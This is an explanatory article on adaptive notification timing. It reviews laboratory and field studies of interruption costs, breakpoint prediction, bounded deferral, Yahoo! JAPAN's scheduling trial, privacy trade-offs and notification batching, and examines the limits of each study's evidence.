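# Adaptive notification timing: how it works, whether it reduces overload, and how it can backfire

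## Why the timing of notifications matters

Adaptive notification timing uses software to choose when a phone or computer presents a notification, which is any message that a device or program presents unasked, by sound, vibration or display. Most notifications appear the instant they arrive, and some follow a fixed schedule, such as a reminder at nine every morning. Adaptive timing instead uses data about the person's situation or past responses. For example, a phone might hold back a shop's discount offer while its owner is typing and display it a few minutes later when the typing stops. Similar software can limit how many notifications a person gets in a day, or withhold some permanently.

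Cruder methods need no data about the person. Batching holds notifications and delivers them together at set times, and researchers have tried it in the field. Silencing turns notifications off, so people see messages only when they open the app.

The case for adaptive timing is that delivering notifications at better moments should cause fewer disruptive interruptions. This should lower cognitive load, the demand that current tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory. Lower load should reduce stress and, if the reduction lasts long enough, burnout. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by prolonged work stress.

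Each link in that chain is plausible but needs its own evidence. An hour-long experiment that times key presses can support the first link, but not claims about a condition that takes months to develop. A survey may find that people who check their phones often are also stressed, without showing which came first.

### What one notification costs

The smallest recorded disruption comes from hearing a notification and not responding to it. In *The hidden cost of a smartphone* (Upshaw, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), students looked at large letters made up of small ones and pressed a key to report whether a target letter appeared at either size. Before each letter, they heard either a vibrating phone or an artificial tone of similar length and volume. Across nearly 38,000 trials from 69 students, answers took an average of 433 milliseconds after the phone sound and 430 after the tone. The students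 made no more errors after one sound than after the other.

The three-millisecond slowdown after the phone sound is small compared with how much response times vary anyway. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of the individual results. The standard deviation here was about 91 milliseconds, so d is roughly 0.04, and by convention 0.2 already counts as small. If one picked an answer at random from each condition, the one after the phone sound would be slower about 51 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. In the same experiment, answers slowed by about 51 milliseconds, a d of 0.49, when the target letter appeared at the unexpected size.

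Scalp electrodes also recorded a stronger N2 in the students after the phone sound. Researchers associate this brain signal with cognitive control, the effort of keeping to a task, so the students may have worked slightly harder to perform almost as well. This effect was small too (d = 0.13), and the team had predicted a weaker control response on the phone trials. The sound was a generic buzz, and no student had reason to think that a message was waiting.

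A message draws more of people's attention when it seems to be their own. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment with 180 students, published in 2026 by Hippolyte Fournier of the University of Lausanne and colleagues. The students did a Stroop task, naming the colour of a word's lettering while ignoring the word itself, such as "blue" printed in red. Meanwhile, pop-ups that looked like phone notifications appeared on the screen. A cover story convinced 60 of the students that the pop-ups were their own messages, relayed from their phones. Another 60 saw realistic notifications that they knew belonged to someone else, and the last 60 saw blurred, unreadable shapes that moved like notifications.

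Students in all three groups answered more slowly for about seven seconds after a notification, and those who thought the messages were their own slowed the most. The group shown blurred shapes isolates the effect of sudden movement, so the extra slowing in the other two groups points to learned habit and personal relevance. Before the task, the students filled in questionnaires on anxiety and on fear of missing out, the worry of missing something important or rewarding. Among students who thought the messages were their own, anxiety had no clear link to how much the notifications disrupted them.

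The slowing lasted seven seconds, but the students kept answering throughout, so each notification delayed them by only a fraction of that time. Fournier argues that the effect still matters because it accumulates, since these students received more than 100 notifications a day on average. At seven seconds each, 100 notifications would cause just under twelve minutes of slower thinking a day. The actual total is lower because many notifications arrive when people are doing nothing demanding.

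Picking up the phone disrupts work much more. In *Labor/leisure decisions in their natural context*, Dora, van Hooff and colleagues (2020) paid 112 students small sums for each trial of a tedious memory task and let them stop to use their own phones whenever they liked. A student who had received a notification in the past 20 seconds or so was about 3.3 times as likely to leave the task for the phone. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 5.6. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, and the average student received only two or three notifications in the session. The team also did not control when messages came, and someone in the middle of a conversation will both get more messages and have more reason to look.

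By contrast, *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* (Greenfield, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) found no difference in comprehension when 37 schoolchildren took one reading test with their phone switched on beside them and another with the phone out of sight. Few notifications arrived during the tests, so the result is mostly about the presence of a phone and leaves open how harmful an interruption is.

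### Better and worse moments

Timing notifications is useful only if interruptions are more disruptive at some moments than at others. Interruptibility is how little an interruption would disrupt a person at a given moment. The usual theory is that it peaks at a breakpoint, a natural gap between two activities, because finishing one activity briefly frees up attention before the next one begins.

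Bailey and Konstan (2006) tested this with 50 people in *On the need for attention-aware systems*. Everyone did the same short tasks, such as adding four numbers or counting words in a table, and also had to handle the same extra items, either a news summary to read or a decision about shares. Half the participants got the extra item midway through a task, and the other half got it just after clicking "finished". Both groups did the same total work, so only the timing differed.

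People interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% to 27% longer on it than on tasks they did without interruption, not counting the time spent on the interruption itself. The same interruptions didn't slow people down when they came between tasks. People interrupted mid-task also rated the interruptions 31% to 106% more annoying, depending on the task. Their anxiety rose by about 12 points over the session on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 6 points for people interrupted between tasks.

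The group interrupted midway through tasks made about two errors per ten tasks and the other group about one. Surprisingly, the extra errors were just as common on tasks without any interruption. Bailey and Konstan suspect that people were holding some attention in reserve for the next pop-up. If so, part of the harm comes from expecting interruptions, and better timing would remove it only if people came to trust that they wouldn't be interrupted mid-task.

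In real work, people rarely signal that they have finished a task. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey looked for breakpoints inside longer tasks: correcting a document, summarising a video and searching the web for a publication. They first had 25 people watch recordings of the tasks and mark where one step ended and another began. The points that many viewers agreed on became the predicted best moments to interrupt, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake. The predicted worst moments fell in the middle of a step, such as while the video was playing. Sixteen new participants then did the tasks while an experimenter, watching their screens from another computer, triggered a full-screen news question at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all.

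Participants found interruptions at the best moments clearly less annoying and frustrating than at the worst ones, and felt less time pressure. They also rated the interrupting program as more respectful of their work. But an ordinary phone interrupts more or less regardless of what its owner is doing, so random moments are a fairer comparison than the worst ones. Average annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with 16 participants and a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in time pressure was statistically reliable. Timing had no detectable effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, although the software logged events only to the nearest second and could have missed a short delay. The experiment supports the claim that well-timed interruptions feel better than badly timed ones, but doesn't establish that good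 timing avoids the problems of random timing.

More precise measurements do detect the difficulty of getting back to work after an interruption. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) had students sort digits in a fixed sequence of six steps, sometimes interrupting them for two or four seconds with a letter-sorting task. The next step took 1,857 milliseconds after an interruption, compared with 1,311 without one. Students also lost their place in 7.3% of cases instead of 1.5%, but once they had the right step, they carried it out as accurately as before. This kind of interruption seems to impair people's memory of their place in the task more than their attention in general. The effect size was 2.17, compared with 0.04 for a buzzing phone. Some of that gap arises because Hirsch and colleagues divided by the spread of each person's average difference,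 which is much narrower than the spread of single answers. Most of the rest arises because the students had to do another task rather than just hear a sound.

Timing mattered here as well, though not quite as the theory predicted. The students appeared to group the six steps into two sets of three, so the gap after the third step should have been the least disruptive place to interrupt. Interruptions there did slow students less than those just before the third step (515 against 639 milliseconds). But an interruption before the second step, inside the first set, was no worse, at 485 milliseconds. Some moments are better for interruptions than others, but identifying them in advance is harder than finding the visible gaps in a task.

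### Checking often and using a phone for long

None of these experiments lasted longer than a few hours. The evidence from conditions closer to daily life is observational, and much of it concerns how often people check their phones rather than how long they spend on them.

For *Stop Fiddling With Your Phone and Go Offline*, Lassila, Aledavood and colleagues (2026) logged the web and app use of 277 adults in Germany for seven months and asked them in four surveys how overloaded with information they felt. Short, repeated use with gaps in between, a pattern the team calls session sparseness, set the highly overloaded apart. Total time on mobile devices predicted overload only weakly, and time on desktop computers did not predict it. According to Aalto University's *Fragmented phone use — not total screen time — is the main driver*, overloaded and non-overloaded people used their devices for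 roughly the same total time.

This is a correlation, and it seems to run in both directions. Sparse use predicted a rise in overload, but higher overload also predicted sparser use the next day. The team based its measures on page and app views, so it is unclear how many of the brief visits began with a notification. Janne Lindqvist, one of the researchers, recommends turning off non-essential notifications and checking messages twice a day, but the study did not test whether this helps.

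The Stroop experiment contains a similar finding. Dolan reports that, over three weeks of phone records, the number of notifications students received and how often they checked their phones predicted their distraction better than total screen time did. The researchers controlled the pop-ups, so they could show experimentally that notifications slowed students down. They did not control students' phone habits, so that link is only a correlation, and people who are easily distracted may simply check more.

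The evidence on stress is weaker than the evidence on overload. Aalto's researchers measured overload in their published study. They reported that overload is correlated with stress and anxiety in a follow-up, which was still under peer review at the time of the university's announcement. This evidence, too, is only correlational. Press coverage has been less careful. *How often you check your phone matters more than how long* (Gioino, 2026) carried a summary line stating that frequent checking predicts stress. The article paired the Aalto findings with a Turkish survey of 439 adults that linked burnout to watching fast, low-quality content. That survey is about what people watch, so it doesn't support the idea that fewer or better-timed notifications would prevent burnout.

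### Who controls the timing

Three parties can decide when a notification reaches someone, and they want different things from it.

The app that sends a notification is the first to set its timing. The app's owner gains engagement, which is measured use of the product, such as opens, active days or time spent. A common measure is the open rate, the share of delivered notifications that people open. The main risk is that users will opt out, withdrawing the app's permission to send notifications. Adamczyk and Bailey point to earlier research suggesting that people may abandon a program they find disrespectful, so the owner also has reason to avoid sending notifications at bad moments.

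Many apps let a learning system decide when to send notifications. The system's policy is the rule it uses to decide whether to send one in a given situation, and its reward is the number its developers set it to increase, such as opens or, in a fitness app, steps walked. A system rewarded for opens will learn when people tap notifications, which may not be when an interruption disrupts them least. To find out whether a new policy does better, the company can run an A/B test, which gives randomly selected users different versions of the system and compares their behaviour.

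The phone's operating system, such as Android or Apple's iOS, comes next because it delivers the notifications that apps send. Unlike a shopping app, it can detect that four other apps are about to send notifications. It can also detect that the phone's owner is typing. Its maker benefits when the phone is more pleasant to own, and has less at stake in whether anyone opens a particular message. Adamczyk and Bailey outlined an "attention manager" for this role, which would hold ordinary notifications until a breakpoint and give urgent ones a deadline. It would deliver the urgent ones at the best moment before the deadline, using the mildest cue that would still get noticed. Bailey and Konstan argue that a delay of a few seconds can be enough. But the operating system has no reliable way to identify which messages matter unless it reads them or relies on the sender's label.

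The last party is whoever acts on the user's behalf, either an employer that sets rules for workplace software or a digital assistant that sorts messages for its owner. An employer gains from fewer errors and less lost time, but also from quick replies, and these goals conflict. An assistant's maker gains if people come to rely on the assistant, so it has a reason to protect their attention. The maker also has the most to lose if the assistant hides an urgent message.

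A delivery company, a phone and an assistant can each handle the same lunch offer differently. The company wants it to arrive at 11:50, when people order. The phone might hold it until its owner stops typing at 12:20, after the owner has eaten, and an assistant might never show it.

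## Predicting when a person can be interrupted

A phone that holds a lunch offer until its owner stops typing must detect the typing, estimate how disruptive an interruption would be and weigh that against the harm of delaying the offer. Most such systems collect sensor data and condense it into features, the measurements that a model takes as input. Someone labels a set of past moments as good or bad for an interruption, and the model learns which features go with the good ones. A decision rule then uses the model's estimate to deliver the notification or hold it.

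Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, described an early version at Microsoft in 2003. Their software recorded which program two office workers had open, whether they were typing, and whether their calendars showed a meeting. A microphone detected conversation, and a camera tracked whether they were facing the screen. The software used these events to compute features for every two seconds of the day, such as whether the worker had been switching between programs.

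To label the data, each worker watched five hours of video of their own office and marked when an interruption would have caused high, medium or low disruption. The model, a Bayesian network (a set of linked conditional probabilities), estimated how likely each level was in a given time slice. It picked the right level 73% of the time for one worker and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the worker's most common level.

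Those accuracies are probably too high, because Horvitz and Apacible picked the test slices at random from the same hours as the training slices. One worker's 9,384 slices contained only 202 changes of cost level, so nearly every test slice had a neighbour in the training data with the same label and similar features.

Most people also wouldn't watch hours of video to get fewer interruptions. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a later Microsoft system that collected labels by occasionally asking people how interruptible they felt, though each question was itself an interruption.

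### Deciding whether to wait

A prediction is only useful with a rule for acting on it. Eric Horvitz's group based theirs on costs: deliver now if interrupting now costs no more than interrupting later plus the cost of the delay. In symbols, deliver now if

C(now) ≤ C(later) + d × t

where d is the cost of each minute's delay and t is the wait in minutes.

Suppose that interrupting someone does 10 units of harm now but would do 3 units at a breakpoint four minutes away. If a message loses 0.5 units of value a minute, the total loss from waiting is 3 + 2 = 5 units, so the software should hold the message until the breakpoint. If the message loses 5 units a minute, the total loss from waiting is 3 + 20 = 23 units, so the software should deliver it immediately. The two options are equally good when the message loses 1.75 units a minute.

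In practice the software can only estimate the probability that the person is busy. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) multiplies the loss from interrupting in each possible state by the probability of that state and adds the results. If the person in the example is 70% likely to be busy and 30% likely to be at a breakpoint already, interrupting now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9. If a message loses 1.5 units a minute, holding it for four minutes brings a total loss of 9, with 6 from the delay and 3 from the interruption at the end. The software should therefore hold the message if the person is certainly busy, but deliver it if the probability is only 70%. A less certain model can lead to a different decision even when the losses are the same.

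The 1999 paper compared alerting someone now with leaving them to find the message when they next checked. If that check is 30 minutes away and the message loses 0.5 units of value a minute, an immediate alert prevents a loss of 15 units from delay but causes a loss of 10, so it is worth sending. Holding the message for four minutes is better still, because the total loss is 5 units.

Horvitz's group later studied this option under the name bounded deferral. The software holds a message until the person becomes free or a maximum wait runs out. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long the maximum should be. Roughly, the software should keep holding the message while another minute's delay would do less harm than the harm of interrupting multiplied by the chance that the person becomes free in that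 minute. For a message about a room change for a two o'clock meeting, delay does little harm at first and much more as two o'clock approaches. If the person is still busy, the best time to interrupt is just before the harm starts to rise steeply.

If busy spells are short, brief delays can be enough to keep most alerts from interrupting them. Achloptas and Horvitz found that 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees over three working days lasted 43 seconds on average. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani used a week of email from two employees to calculate that a maximum wait of four minutes would have cut the alerts arriving during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other.

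These figures come from logs, and nobody actually received delayed alerts. The employees had defined "busy" using simple rules about which program was open and whether anyone was talking nearby. A quick look at another window could end a busy spell even if the person was still concentrating, so real spells of concentration may last longer than 43 seconds.

Someone also has to set the costs. *Considering Costs of Interruption and Deferral in Routing Interpersonal Communications* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2016) describes a call-routing system in which users set them in dollars. An employee could decide, for example, that missing a call from anyone they were due to meet that day would cost $10. The system put the call through if that was more than the estimated cost of interrupting the employee. It used the recipient's costs because the caller was the one asking for attention, although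 the designers noted that a system could also weigh both sides equally or follow a company's goals.

Only six people tested the version with learned models, because training a personal model took too much effort for ordinary users. A simpler version let people write rules such as "forward to my cell phone when my computer is locked", and 933 employees were using it when the team wrote the paper.

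### The Yahoo! JAPAN trial

A far larger test of breakpoint detection ran in September 2016 on Yahoo! JAPAN's Android app, which had more than 10 million installations. The trial covered 687,840 users for 21 days, and for about 340,000 of them the app held notifications until it detected a breakpoint. *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild* (Tsubouchi and Okoshi, 2017) describes the model used in the trial.

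The app used data that a phone already has: the hour, the owner's physical activity, the ringtone volume, the vibration and silent settings, the type of network connection, and whether the phone was asleep or awake. It also recorded each change of state, such as when a phone that had been lying still started to tilt. Together, these data produced 387 features.

The model was linear, so it multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Whenever the sensor data changed, the app recalculated the total to judge whether the user had reached a breakpoint. The phones uploaded their logs every night, a server recalculated the weights from all the data so far, and the phones downloaded the new model. The weights for the first day came from a pilot with 39 devices over 35 days.

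The app delayed notifications by about four minutes on average, and users responded 49.7% faster, measured from delivery and so not counting the delay. Tsubouchi and Okoshi report that in most cases the delay didn't make users click later, and could even make them click earlier. Clicks and engagement also rose over the three weeks.

The trial used clicks to label data from hundreds of thousands of people. If a user clicked a notification within ten seconds, the software labelled that moment a true breakpoint. This labelling took almost no extra work, but the system learned when people were ready to click rather than when their cognitive load was low.

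The changes in the model's weights over the three weeks suggest which signals it learned to use. Some of the largest increases were for changes in the ringtone volume, especially turning it up, and for the phone going from still to tilting, which usually means someone has picked it up. The weights that fell most were for features that recorded no change.

A person who has just picked up their phone can easily click a notification, even if they picked it up to look up a figure for a report and the notification interrupts that task. The students in Dora's experiment who left a tedious task for their phones would also have produced "true breakpoints" if they had clicked quickly enough. If someone resting between tasks read a notification and ignored it, that moment would be counted as a bad time to interrupt.

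Yahoo! JAPAN judged the next version by clicks as well. *Real-World Product Deployment of Adaptive Push Notification Scheduling on Smartphones* (Okoshi, Tsubouchi and Tokuda, 2019) reports that the redesigned system raised the click rate by up to 60.7% in a 28-day test on 382,518 users. The company then turned it on for everyone, more than 10 million Android users according to Keio University's *Attention Management*. Many platforms also predict click rates when deciding whether to send a notification at all.

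### Clicks compared with mental effort

Whether people click on a notification does give some indication of how focused they are. For *AttenTrack* (2025), Lin, Liu and colleagues asked 43 Android users to answer a short survey ten seconds after a notification arrived, and collected 9,002 responses. People rated their focus from 1 to 5, reported what they did with the notification and explained why in their own words. Their average focus was 2.1 when they opened a notification, 2.9 when they ignored it and 3.8 when they hadn't noticed it.

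The explanations also support the idea of breakpoints, at least for the moment just after a task ends. People who said they had just finished something opened 61% of notifications, compared with 49% for people who were about to start something. But about two-thirds of the reasons people gave for opening a notification were about the notification itself, such as a message needing a reply. A model trained on clicks could therefore classify a moment as good for interrupting when the person opened the notification only because the message interested them.

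Researchers have to ask people about mental effort to find out whether good timing reduces it. Okoshi, Nozaki and colleagues (2015) did this before the Yahoo! JAPAN trial, in *Towards Attention-aware Adaptive Notification on Smart Phones*, using a system called Attelia. It detected breakpoints from taps, scrolling and screen changes, and worked only while someone was using the phone. Its training data came from eight people who used five common apps and pressed a floating button whenever they switched activities. The software divided their use into 2.5-second frames with 45 features each. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, classified 82.6% of the frames correctly.

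In the laboratory, 37 people wrote emails and used apps while full-screen windows interrupted them with a paragraph of news to read and choose a title for. The windows appeared at detected breakpoints, at other moments, at random or not at all. After each task, people filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that scores workload out of 100 and covers mental demand, time pressure, frustration and other strains. In a field study, 30 people then had Attelia on their own phones for 16 days. Each day the software picked random timing, breakpoint timing or no interruptions, and participants rated their workload every evening.

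Okoshi and colleagues reported that breakpoint timing cut cognitive load by 46% in the laboratory and 33% in the field. Both figures cover only the people they classed as sensitive to timing, who were 19 of the 37 laboratory participants and 13 of the 27 field participants with usable data. The percentages are reductions in the workload added by interruptions, not in the total workload score.

| Average workload score | No interruptions | Random timing | Breakpoint timing |
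|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, sensitive (19 people) | 33.0 | 54.5 | 44.6 |
| Laboratory, others (18 people) | 48.1 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| Field, sensitive (13 people) | 34.2 | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Field, others (14 people) | 36.7 | 38.5 | 38.7 |

For sensitive people in the field study, the overall workload score fell by 11%, from 51.1 to 45.5. Across all 27 people, the average fell by 6%, from about 44.6 to 41.9. The team identified the sensitive people afterwards, by how much their workload scores varied. Choosing people this way makes any difference look larger, though it doesn't guarantee that the difference will favor breakpoint timing. A phone maker also couldn't tell in advance which customers would benefit.

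Attelia provides better evidence about cognitive load than the Yahoo! JAPAN trial, despite having a tiny fraction of the participants. It suggests that breakpoint timing makes interruptions somewhat less taxing for about half of people, those who are more sensitive to them, and makes little difference to the rest. For the sensitive group, having no interruptions lowered workload more than timing them well did.

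### Choosing how a notification appears

Software on headsets and smart glasses can also make a notification less disruptive by changing which sense it engages or where it appears in the field of view, rather than when it arrives.

*HeadRoom* (Dissanayake, Sasikumar and Nanayakkara, 2026) tested a system that chooses whether to deliver a notification by sight or by sound. The system takes video and sound from the wearer's point of view and continually predicts what will come next in each. When the video is hard to predict, it treats the wearer's vision as busy and uses a sound instead, and when the sound is hard to predict, it uses the display. The idea comes from predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain has to do more processing when the senses deliver something unexpected.

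The team showed 25 people three six-minute videos in a headset and asked them to pull a trigger whenever they saw a white square or heard a tone. The system sent these signals to the sense it judged freer, to the one it judged busier, or to either at random. For the 22 people in the final analysis, this choice made no reliable difference when the three videos were combined. In the most demanding video, people responded 114 milliseconds faster when the signal went to the freer sense than when it went to the busier one. They were only 22 milliseconds faster than with random choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their workload ratings didn't differ. So the experiment gives some evidence that choosing the busier sense slows people down, but doesn't establish that choosing the freer sense is better than choosing at random.

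Changing where a notification appears has had a clearer effect on workload. Mixed reality overlays virtual objects on the physical world, and its headsets usually show every notification near the centre of the view. In *Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this placement with one based on urgency. Non-urgent messages became small icons that people had to turn their heads to see, moderately urgent ones hovered above the hand, and very urgent ones started at the left and moved into the centre over two seconds.

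Eighteen people tried both arrangements in a virtual-reality simulation while they collected balls in a maze, counted upwards in twos and read a text. Each task lasted about five minutes and included ten notifications. People rated mental demand, time pressure, frustration and overall workload lower with the urgency-based arrangement, and 13 of the 18 preferred it. Both arrangements delivered notifications at random intervals, so the improvement came from placement, not timing. Notifications came every 20 to 30 seconds, much more often than in ordinary life, which may have exaggerated the benefit.

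The experiment also explored how many mistakes people would put up with. Two researchers had labelled the messages in advance, and participants often disagreed with them about what was urgent. Zheng and colleagues added together two error rates: the share of non-urgent messages shown too prominently and the share of urgent ones shown as non-urgent. They then fitted a curve to predict each person's preference:

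log-odds of preferring the urgency-based arrangement = 7.27 − 12.93 × (sum of the two error rates)

The log-odds are zero, meaning people would split evenly, when the two rates add up to about 0.56, for example if the system wrongly promotes 30% of non-urgent messages and wrongly demotes 26% of urgent ones. By the same formula, about 89% of people would prefer the urgency-based arrangement if the rates totaled 0.4, and about 14% would if they totaled 0.7.

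The break-even point is a rough estimate because the study had 18 participants, only five of whom preferred the standard arrangement. The team also inferred errors from behaviour, so a very urgent message counted as misclassified if the person didn't deal with it within 15 seconds, even if they hadn't noticed it. The formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, although two participants chose the standard arrangement because they found the risk of missing something urgent unacceptable. A real product would have to classify urgency automatically, perhaps with a filter based on the message text, and would misclassify some messages.

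### New people and different days

A model that works for one person can fail for another. Horvitz and Apacible tested two office workers' models on each other's data, and the models were right 28% and 32% of the time, worse than always guessing the tested worker's most common level of interruptibility. A model trained on three people did better, at 55% and 66%, but its training data included the two workers it was tested on.

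Lin and colleagues ran a harder test, training their models on everyone except one person and then predicting that person's focus, as a system would have to do on the first day with a new phone. Their results were modestly better than always guessing the more common answer. The best model separated "less focused" from "more focused" moments with 65% accuracy, when about 52% of all reports were "less focused". Accuracy was 71% for telling "completely unfocused" from everything else, when about 63% of reports belonged to the larger group.

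A model trained on about two weeks of someone's own reports was nearly 10% more accurate than the general model. Adding what people had written about their activities and state of mind helped even more, raising accuracy to 77%. Much of what determines whether someone is focused, such as being in a class or having just finished a job, seems hard to detect from a phone's sensors.

The Yahoo! JAPAN system used the same weights for everyone, so it didn't need to be trained for each person. Most of the weights settled within about three days because the system had so many users. On holidays, however, the weights became larger and many features changed rank, so Tsubouchi and Okoshi recommended separate models for working days and holidays. A shared model may also work poorly for people with unusual routines. A night-shift nurse would get the same weights as an office worker, and the predictions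 may not be equally good for both, even if the weights are stable.

### The privacy cost of sensing

A system that judges whether people can be interrupted has to monitor them almost continuously, including when no notification is waiting. Attelia used Android's accessibility service, which lets software observe what someone does in other apps. One of its 45 features was how often the person interacted with a password field. Attelia could detect breakpoints without an outside server, while the Yahoo! JAPAN app uploaded its sensor logs every night so the company could retrain the shared model.

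More intrusive sensors don't always improve accuracy much. When Horvitz and Apacible left out the camera and microphone and used only computer activity and the calendar, accuracy fell from 73% to 69% for one worker and from 64% to 63% for the other. With losses that small, many people would reasonably choose not to have a camera in their office.

Lin and colleagues' app recorded which other app was open and what the person was physically doing. They collected no notification text and kept the data on participants' phones until the study ended. They describe their model's inputs as not sensitive, but a few weeks of such records could reveal when someone sleeps, commutes and uses a dating app.

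HeadRoom needs the most revealing data, because it relies on constant video and sound from the wearer's surroundings. Its model is small enough to run on a headset in about 11 milliseconds per step, so the recordings don't have to leave the device. But the camera and microphone also pick up other people, who may not have agreed to be recorded.

The system's decisions can also reveal information. A caller who is sent straight to voicemail may guess that the other person is in a meeting. Horvitz and colleagues designed their call-routing system to keep the reasons for each decision confidential unless the user chose to share them.

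## Delivering notifications in batches or not at all

Batching and silencing notifications can reduce interruptions without any sensing. Researchers have tested both in daily life, for periods of a day to two weeks. Their trials applied the same fixed rules to every person on every day, so they can't show that adaptive timing works, but they do set the benchmark it has to beat. If three deliveries a day at fixed hours relieve stress as well as software that monitors the user all day, there is little reason to accept the monitoring.

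### Why a fixed schedule might help

Batching should reduce how often notifications interrupt people. Someone who gets 60 notifications over 16 waking hours gets one every 16 minutes on average. Hourly batches would reduce the number of interruptions to 16 a day, and three daily batches would reduce it to three. Each batch takes longer to read than a single notification, but the person switches tasks only once to read it.

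Knowing when notifications will arrive might also free up attention. Bailey and Konstan suspected that people hold some in reserve for the next interruption, which would be unnecessary for someone who knows that nothing will arrive before three o'clock.

The other argument for batching is that it should weaken the habit of checking the phone. Rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals are especially good at keeping a behaviour going. Most checks turn up nothing, but any check might turn up something good, so people keep checking. If notifications come only at set hours, checking the lock screen between those hours is never rewarded.

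That argument has a gap, because batching usually delays the alert but not the message. Someone who opens a messaging app between batches may still find something new, so the reward for checking is as unpredictable as before. People who miss getting alerts could end up interrupting themselves as often as their phones used to interrupt them. Self-interruption is already common. *Checking email less frequently reduces stress* (Kushlev and Dunn, 2015) cites a diary study in which people at work started 40% of their interruptions themselves.

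A fixed schedule also doesn't adjust to the situation or the message. A 3 p.m. batch may arrive in the middle of a meeting. If messages come in evenly between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., batches at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. delay them by three hours on average, and hourly batches delay them by 30 minutes. Both delays are much longer than the average in the Yahoo! JAPAN trial. Friends and managers who expect quick replies will still expect them when notifications are batched.

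### A trial of three batches a day

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, compared two batching schedules with ordinary delivery and with no notifications. In March 2017 they recruited smartphone owners in India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The 237 people in the analysis had an average age of 30. 19% were women, 85% had jobs, and many worked in information technology.

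For the first week, everyone's notifications arrived as usual. For the next two weeks, each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups: ordinary delivery (the control group), a batch every hour, three batches a day at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m., or no notifications. An Android app enforced the schedule, and people couldn't change its settings. They could still open any other app and read whatever had arrived.

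Each evening after seven, people answered short questions about their day, such as how stressed or productive they had felt. Once a week they filled in longer questionnaires on the main topics, including one on inattention from a screening test for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The app counted how often they unlocked their phones.

The table gives each group's difference from the control group as Cohen's d. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant before any correction for the number of tests.

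| Outcome | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling interrupted by notifications | −0.48* | −0.43* | −0.74* |
| Inattention (questionnaire) | −0.65* | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Stress (questionnaire) | −0.56* | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Perceived productivity (questionnaire) | 0.58* | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Phone unlocks per day | −0.60* | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Feeling of missing important notifications | 0.68* | 0.40 | 0.53* |
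| Anxiety (questionnaire) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.56* |

In a study by Fitz and colleagues, delivering notifications in three batches a day had moderate benefits. People in that group were less inattentive and less stressed, felt more productive, and unlocked their phones 37 times a day, compared with 57 in the control group. They also felt more strongly that they were missing important notifications, which was the largest effect the study found for three batches.

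Hourly batches changed almost nothing except how interrupted people felt. People with no notifications felt the least interrupted, but they were more anxious than the control group and no less stressed or inattentive.

The paper on this trial contradicts itself about productivity and stress, which may mislead readers who look it up. In the abstract, Fitz and colleagues write that people who received three batches felt more productive, but in the next sentence they list "lower productivity" among the effects. In the results section, they write that this group had greater stress. In their table of averages, however, the three-batch group had higher productivity than the control group (3.97 versus 3.45) and lower stress (5.49 versus 6.82).

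The table also contains errors. It lists an effect size of 1.00 for enjoyment of work, but the two averages differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It gives the group without notifications an average stress score of 7.02, although the paper describes the answers as running from 1 to 7. These errors don't overturn the main findings, since the effect sizes for stress and productivity match the averages and spreads in the table.

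### How far to trust the result

Fitz and colleagues' table of results compares three groups with the control group on 28 outcomes, which makes 84 comparisons. If the schedules had no effect, about four of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, but 19 did. However, many of the outcomes overlap, and someone who reports a good day on one question will tend to do so on the others.

The team did not correct for the number of tests. A strict correction would divide the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, so a difference among the four groups would count only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.18% of the time. Only inattention and feeling interrupted meet that standard, while stress (1.4%), productivity (2.5%) and anxiety (2.5%) do not. Such a correction is probably too strict for overlapping outcomes, but it suggests that the finding on attention is better supported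 than the finding on stress.

Each group had only about 59 people. A comparison between groups of that size has a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 or more but will usually miss one of 0.2, so hourly batches might have a small benefit that the trial missed. Statistically significant effects in a trial this small also tend to be overestimates. The team compared each schedule with ordinary delivery but did not test three batches directly against hourly ones, so the advantage of three batches is less certain than it looks in the table.

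Fitz and colleagues also excluded 108 people, 31% of the total, who had completed less than three-quarters of the surveys. They had set this rule in advance, and people were about as likely to drop out of the treatment groups as the control group. But different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. If those who hated waiting for their messages quit the batching groups while bored people quit the control group, batching would look better than it is. The baseline week could have shown whether the groups differed from the start, but the published analysis compares them only during the two treatment weeks.

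Nearly all the outcomes were self-reported, and participants knew which schedule they were on. Fitz and colleagues argue that expectations are unlikely to explain the results because participants asked several weeks later didn't report having noticed the benefits, which is somewhat reassuring. The phone's count of unlocks is better evidence because it doesn't depend on self-reports, but the overall difference in unlocks among the four groups narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold.

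Three of the six authors were affiliated with Synapse, the company that designed the app. The app was not on sale, but a company that builds such software has an interest in the result.

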